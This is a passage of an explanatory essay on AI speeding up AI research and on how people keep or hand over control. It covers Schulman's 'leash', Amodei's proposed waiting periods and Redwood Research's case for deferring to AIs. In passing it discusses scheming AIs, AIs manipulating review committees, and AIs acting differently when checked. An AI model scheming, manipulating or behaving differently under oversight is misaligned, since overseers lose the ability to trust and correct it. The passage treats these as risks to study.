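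METR later found that progress has doubled in speed, but this doesn't settle whether the speed-up can sustain itself. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, takes the possibility seriously. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summed up METR's view in a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training alone, but that the pace of development could still accelerate further by default.

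On 10 November Anthropic said it had met a threshold in its safety policy that concerns AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, the company had said its newest released model probably didn't meet the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish what AI could do from what companies let it do. People might keep research jobs that AI could take over, because companies are slow to change or the law requires a person to do the work.

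### Keeping people in by rule

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, doubted that people would stay in charge without such a rule. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), he imagined AI systems that do what their developers intend and outperform people at practically every job. Companies run by AI could then decide faster than those run by people, and would be easier to manage because AI workers don't need motivation or pay. Owners would have good reasons to hand over more and more decisions. He thought the same might happen in armies and governments. People could lose control this way even if nobody wanted them to and the AI never misbehaved.

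He suggested a "leash", in which the AI itself asks a person before doing anything consequential, such as spending a large sum or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons, drawbacks and benefits rather than just click "OK", so the AI might have to teach them the background and even quiz them. This is a much higher standard than the approvals described earlier, and meeting it takes a lot of time. If an AI makes 200 such decisions a day and each takes 20 minutes to understand, eight people working eight-hour days could not quite keep up.

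Schulman called his idea "deeply flawed". He expected a lot of pressure to drop it because it slows things down, and he worried that regulators would instead go too far and protect jobs that no longer need people. In its favour, developers could start immediately, since asking before spending money or sharing passwords already protects users from fraud.

A legal minimum wait could relieve the competitive pressure, at least among companies under the same law. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that Congress make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that quotes him, adds that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, except for safety research.

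The proposal uses Amdahl's law as a safeguard. Suppose a company takes 90 days to build a model, and AI cuts that to 10. With a 90-day wait after each model, the full cycle shrinks only from 180 days to 100. People would have time to study each model, though the wait doesn't ensure that they learn enough. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had said nothing about who would keep the regulator honest, and that such rules protect the companies that can afford lawyers. The waits could also let foreign rivals catch up. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so 90-day waits could use up that lead within two to four generations if the rivals didn't slow down too.

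### Handing over on purpose

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, sets out a very different response. It expects that keeping people in most decisions will become too slow. On this view, if AI systems are going to take over anyway, it is better to choose when, and to make sure the right systems do. "Deferring" here means letting AIs do virtually all the work of building safer successors, managing dangers and making strategic decisions.

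Several conditions have to hold first. The AIs must not be *schemers*, systems that secretly work against the people in charge. They must keep accepting correction from a human group or institution. They must also be competent at work that nobody can check properly, such as anticipating new safety problems or deciding when to slow down, and they must try to do it well. People would keep the long-term decisions about values, such as how the Earth should be governed.

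Redwood Research recommends deferring to AIs that are only slightly more capable than this work requires, because a more capable system is harder to oversee and more likely to be a schemer. The first AIs needn't be perfect if they can make their successors safer and those successors do the same. Redwood Research calls this self-correcting situation a "Basin of Good Deference". It is fairly confident that something like it exists but unsure how hard it would be to reach.

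The change can be gradual. If AIs were trustworthy at everything except strategy, people could plan to do the strategy only until a later system could take over. Once the conditions are securely met, the recommendation is to complete the handover, because human thinking could quickly become too slow to compete.

The case for deferring to AIs depends heavily on being able to tell whether the conditions for it hold. Someone must decide whether an AI can be trusted with work that people cannot check, and most of the evidence will come from work they could check. Redwood Research tentatively estimates that AIs that start out well have a more than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with a lead of about a month, but it assumes that people have dealt with scheming separately. It also says that deferring in a hurry "poses huge risks" and that more time would be much better.

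### What might people still be needed for?

Physical work is the most visible human contribution today, but better robots could take it over. Private knowledge may remain a human contribution for longer, because people keep acquiring it. The agents could use Bérczi's hint about the conjectures once he had written it down, but other mathematicians will notice things that aren't in any file. How much of this knowledge reaches an AI depends on how much of their work people record.

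Responsibility is a reason to involve a person that doesn't depend on the person's skill. A hospital may want a doctor to answer for a treatment even if an AI chose it and would choose better than the doctor. This reason remains as the AI improves, but the doctor will be more tempted to sign the treatment plan without reading it.

Values are the most disputed case. One argument is that people will always be needed here, because something is a human value only if people hold it. An AI may be better than a particular person at working out what those values imply. But if nobody would endorse what it did, even after careful thought, then it didn't act on human values. So people would always have to confirm that the AI had understood their values.

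The opposing argument is that an AI could learn to predict the verdicts of a committee that reviews its proposals. If its predictions were accurate, it could use them instead of consulting the committee. This might be safer, since an AI that talks to a real committee can manipulate it. But someone has to check whether the predictions are accurate, and that requires real verdicts. Even if the AI makes millions of decisions, spot-checking about 300 predictions against real verdicts and finding no disagreement would be good evidence that it is wrong less than 1% of the time. People would have to repeat the check as values change, though, and an AI that behaves differently when it knows people are checking could still pass.

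Experts may also not have a single verdict for an AI to predict. In the Robin project, experts who compared the same two hypotheses twice gave the same answer only 61% of the time. If the two answers were independent, even a perfect model of those experts could match their individual verdicts at most about 73% of the time. An AI could predict the average opinion or what the experts would say after more thought. These can differ, and choosing between them is a value judgement too.

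When people make a decision, they also exercise their right to make it, and even a perfect prediction leaves that out. If a pollster could predict an election exactly, most voters would still object to cancelling it, because they would see the decision as theirs to make.

### Experts who are seldom asked

A hybrid process needs experts who are still good at their work when they are consulted. There is limited but worrying evidence that AI can erode their skills. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies by experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The doctors weren't randomly assigned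 to use AI, so other changes, such as different patients or a heavier workload, could explain part of the drop.

If such a loss lowered the experts' reliability at the weak steps from 95% to 80%, the forty-step project's chance of success would drop from 71% to about 43%. The AI would still be right to ask them, since it would get those steps right only 60% of the time on its own. But it might not detect that their answers had become worse, and would then rely on them too much.

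A slower problem is that some people may never learn the skill. Anthropic interviewed 58 of its customers for *Working with AI*, a November 2026 report that HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* summarises. At one law firm, AI had begun writing first drafts of some documents, so junior lawyers lost a chance to learn by drafting. The firm responded by having junior and senior lawyers correct the AI's drafts together. This is sensible, but it is one firm's account, and correcting a draft may not teach everything that writing one does. Anthropic's own engineers now spend more of their time reviewing code than writing it, but today's reviewers mostly learned by writing code.

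A laboratory could keep its experts in practice by sending them questions it doesn't need answered. If it already knows the answers, it can also measure how reliable each expert is. The routing rule requires that measurement, and most systems lack it. One practice question a week at \$500 would cost \$26,000 a year for each expert. This spending would show no immediate benefit, so it would be easy to cut.
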